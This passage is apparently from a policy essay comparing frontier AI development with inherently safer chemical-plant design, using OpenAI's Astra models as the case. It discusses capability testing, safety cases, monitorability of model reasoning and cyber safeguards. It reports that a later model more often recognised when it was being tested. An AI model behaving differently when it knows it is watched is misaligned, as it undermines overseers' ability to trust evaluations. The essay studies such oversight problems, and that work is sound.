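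Tests during training can still reveal a danger only after much of the computing has been used. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing used in training doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. If a run uses 100 units of computing and the last scheduled test comes at 50, a test at the end could reveal a new danger after half of the computing has been used without a check.

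OpenAI tested Astra before release and before some internal use. After internal evaluations, it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, and during training it ran a benchmark of unsafe actions, such as deleting data (OpenAI). Testing before internal use is an improvement, because the Hugging Face attack came from models inside the company, but the architecture was already fixed by the time of these tests.

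Legal requirements also focus on deployment. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier models and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its risk assessment covers external deployments and, in some cases, internal deployments where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework goes beyond these legal requirements. In August the EU gained powers to inspect models due for release, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers, according to the article on Lieu's website. A regulator that inspects a finished model is in the same position as one that reads a plant's first safety report after construction.

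Some researchers have proposed that developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it, and counts design as part of development. Under this approach, a developer would have to defend its choice of architecture before spending money on training. It would know little about the model at that point, but it could use evidence from earlier models and small experiments, and explain how it would monitor a model whose reasoning it expected to be harder to read.

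A safety case could also give credit for built-in measures, as some existing policies already do in a limited way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous ability, and Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies, and monitoring of all tool use by outside customers, which has a "significant compute cost". A model without the dangerous ability would not need these safeguards against it, so a developer that leaves the ability out gets full credit. A developer that reduces the ability gets credit only if the model drops below a threshold, as with the severity categories in layer of protection analysis.

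Readable reasoning earns credit less reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly 30 pages to monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which is close to what Korbak and colleagues had asked for. OpenAI then released the model with lower monitorability and better alignment test results. Weighing the two together is reasonable, but without a minimum level of monitorability, developers can use good results in other tests to justify any loss of it. Those results are also getting harder to interpret. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. The more often a model recognises a test, the less its good behaviour there proves, and the more useful it is to read its reasoning.

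### Systems that are easier to analyse

The most modest way to keep a model analysable is to keep the ordinary transformer, though it needs more computing than a looped design would. Korbak and colleagues suggest research on hybrids that keep some reasoning visible and do the rest without writing it out, and by OpenAI's account Astra is a cautious version of this. It is still unclear how much looping a model can have before a monitor starts to miss things, but a company could measure this on small models before it settles on the architecture of a large one.

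In an ordinary neural network, nearly every unit connects to many others, which makes it hard to follow how the network reaches an answer. Researchers, including some at OpenAI, have trained small sparse language models, in which almost all connections are set to zero, and could trace how these models did simple tasks. But sparse models need far more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading product this way soon. For now, they may be most useful as small research models that help people understand larger ones.

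Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and another co-author of the 2025 paper on chains of thought, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. This is closer to inherently safer design than monitoring an agent is, because a system that takes no actions can't break into another company's computers. People could still misuse its answers. The system couldn't fill in forms, update records or test software for users, which are the abilities OpenAI advertises most heavily in Astra. Bengio has also suggested using such a system to check the actions of ordinary agents, which would make it an add-on protection.

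### Where the comparison with chemical plants breaks down

Models have much shorter lives than plants. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, while the plant at Institute made MIC for 45 years. Developers get a new concept stage with each generation of models, every year or so. A team that finds a better architecture too late for one generation can use it in the next, much as Mansfield and Cassidy wanted engineers to think about the "plant after next". These frequent opportunities help only if the developer gives safety enough weight. Astra was a new generation, and OpenAI adopted a cheaper design for it that may also have made the model harder to monitor.

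AI developers also know less about the hazard when they start than chemical engineers do. An engineer can look up whether a solvent burns, but OpenAI learned how capable Astra was at cyberattacks by testing it. Some abilities are roughly predictable, since a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at finding flaws in programs. Still, Collingridge's dilemma is more serious for AI than for most chemical hazards. Developers do have the advantage that they can stop a training run halfway, test a copy of the model and change course, whereas engineers can't run a half-built plant to test its safety.

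The dangerous ability may be what customers are paying for, and this is the hardest difference to get around. Nobody bought Union Carbide's pesticide for the MIC used to make it, so a route without MIC could give customers the same product. OpenAI advertises Astra's skill at cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* describes how the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws during a test. OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers. The same skill helps defenders fix flaws and attackers exploit them. In this respect Astra is more like petrol, which, as Hendershot pointed out, nobody can make without a flammability hazard.

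OpenAI responded by limiting the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers, which is add-on protection. A developer could instead leave the relevant knowledge out of the public model and train it into a separate version for trusted users, as Rathi and Radford suggested for other subjects. When their filters removed medicine, the model also lost some ability in biology, and cybersecurity probably overlaps with ordinary programming even more than medicine does with biology. If the public version became much worse at writing software, few customers would want it, and restricting access to the full model would remain the main protection.
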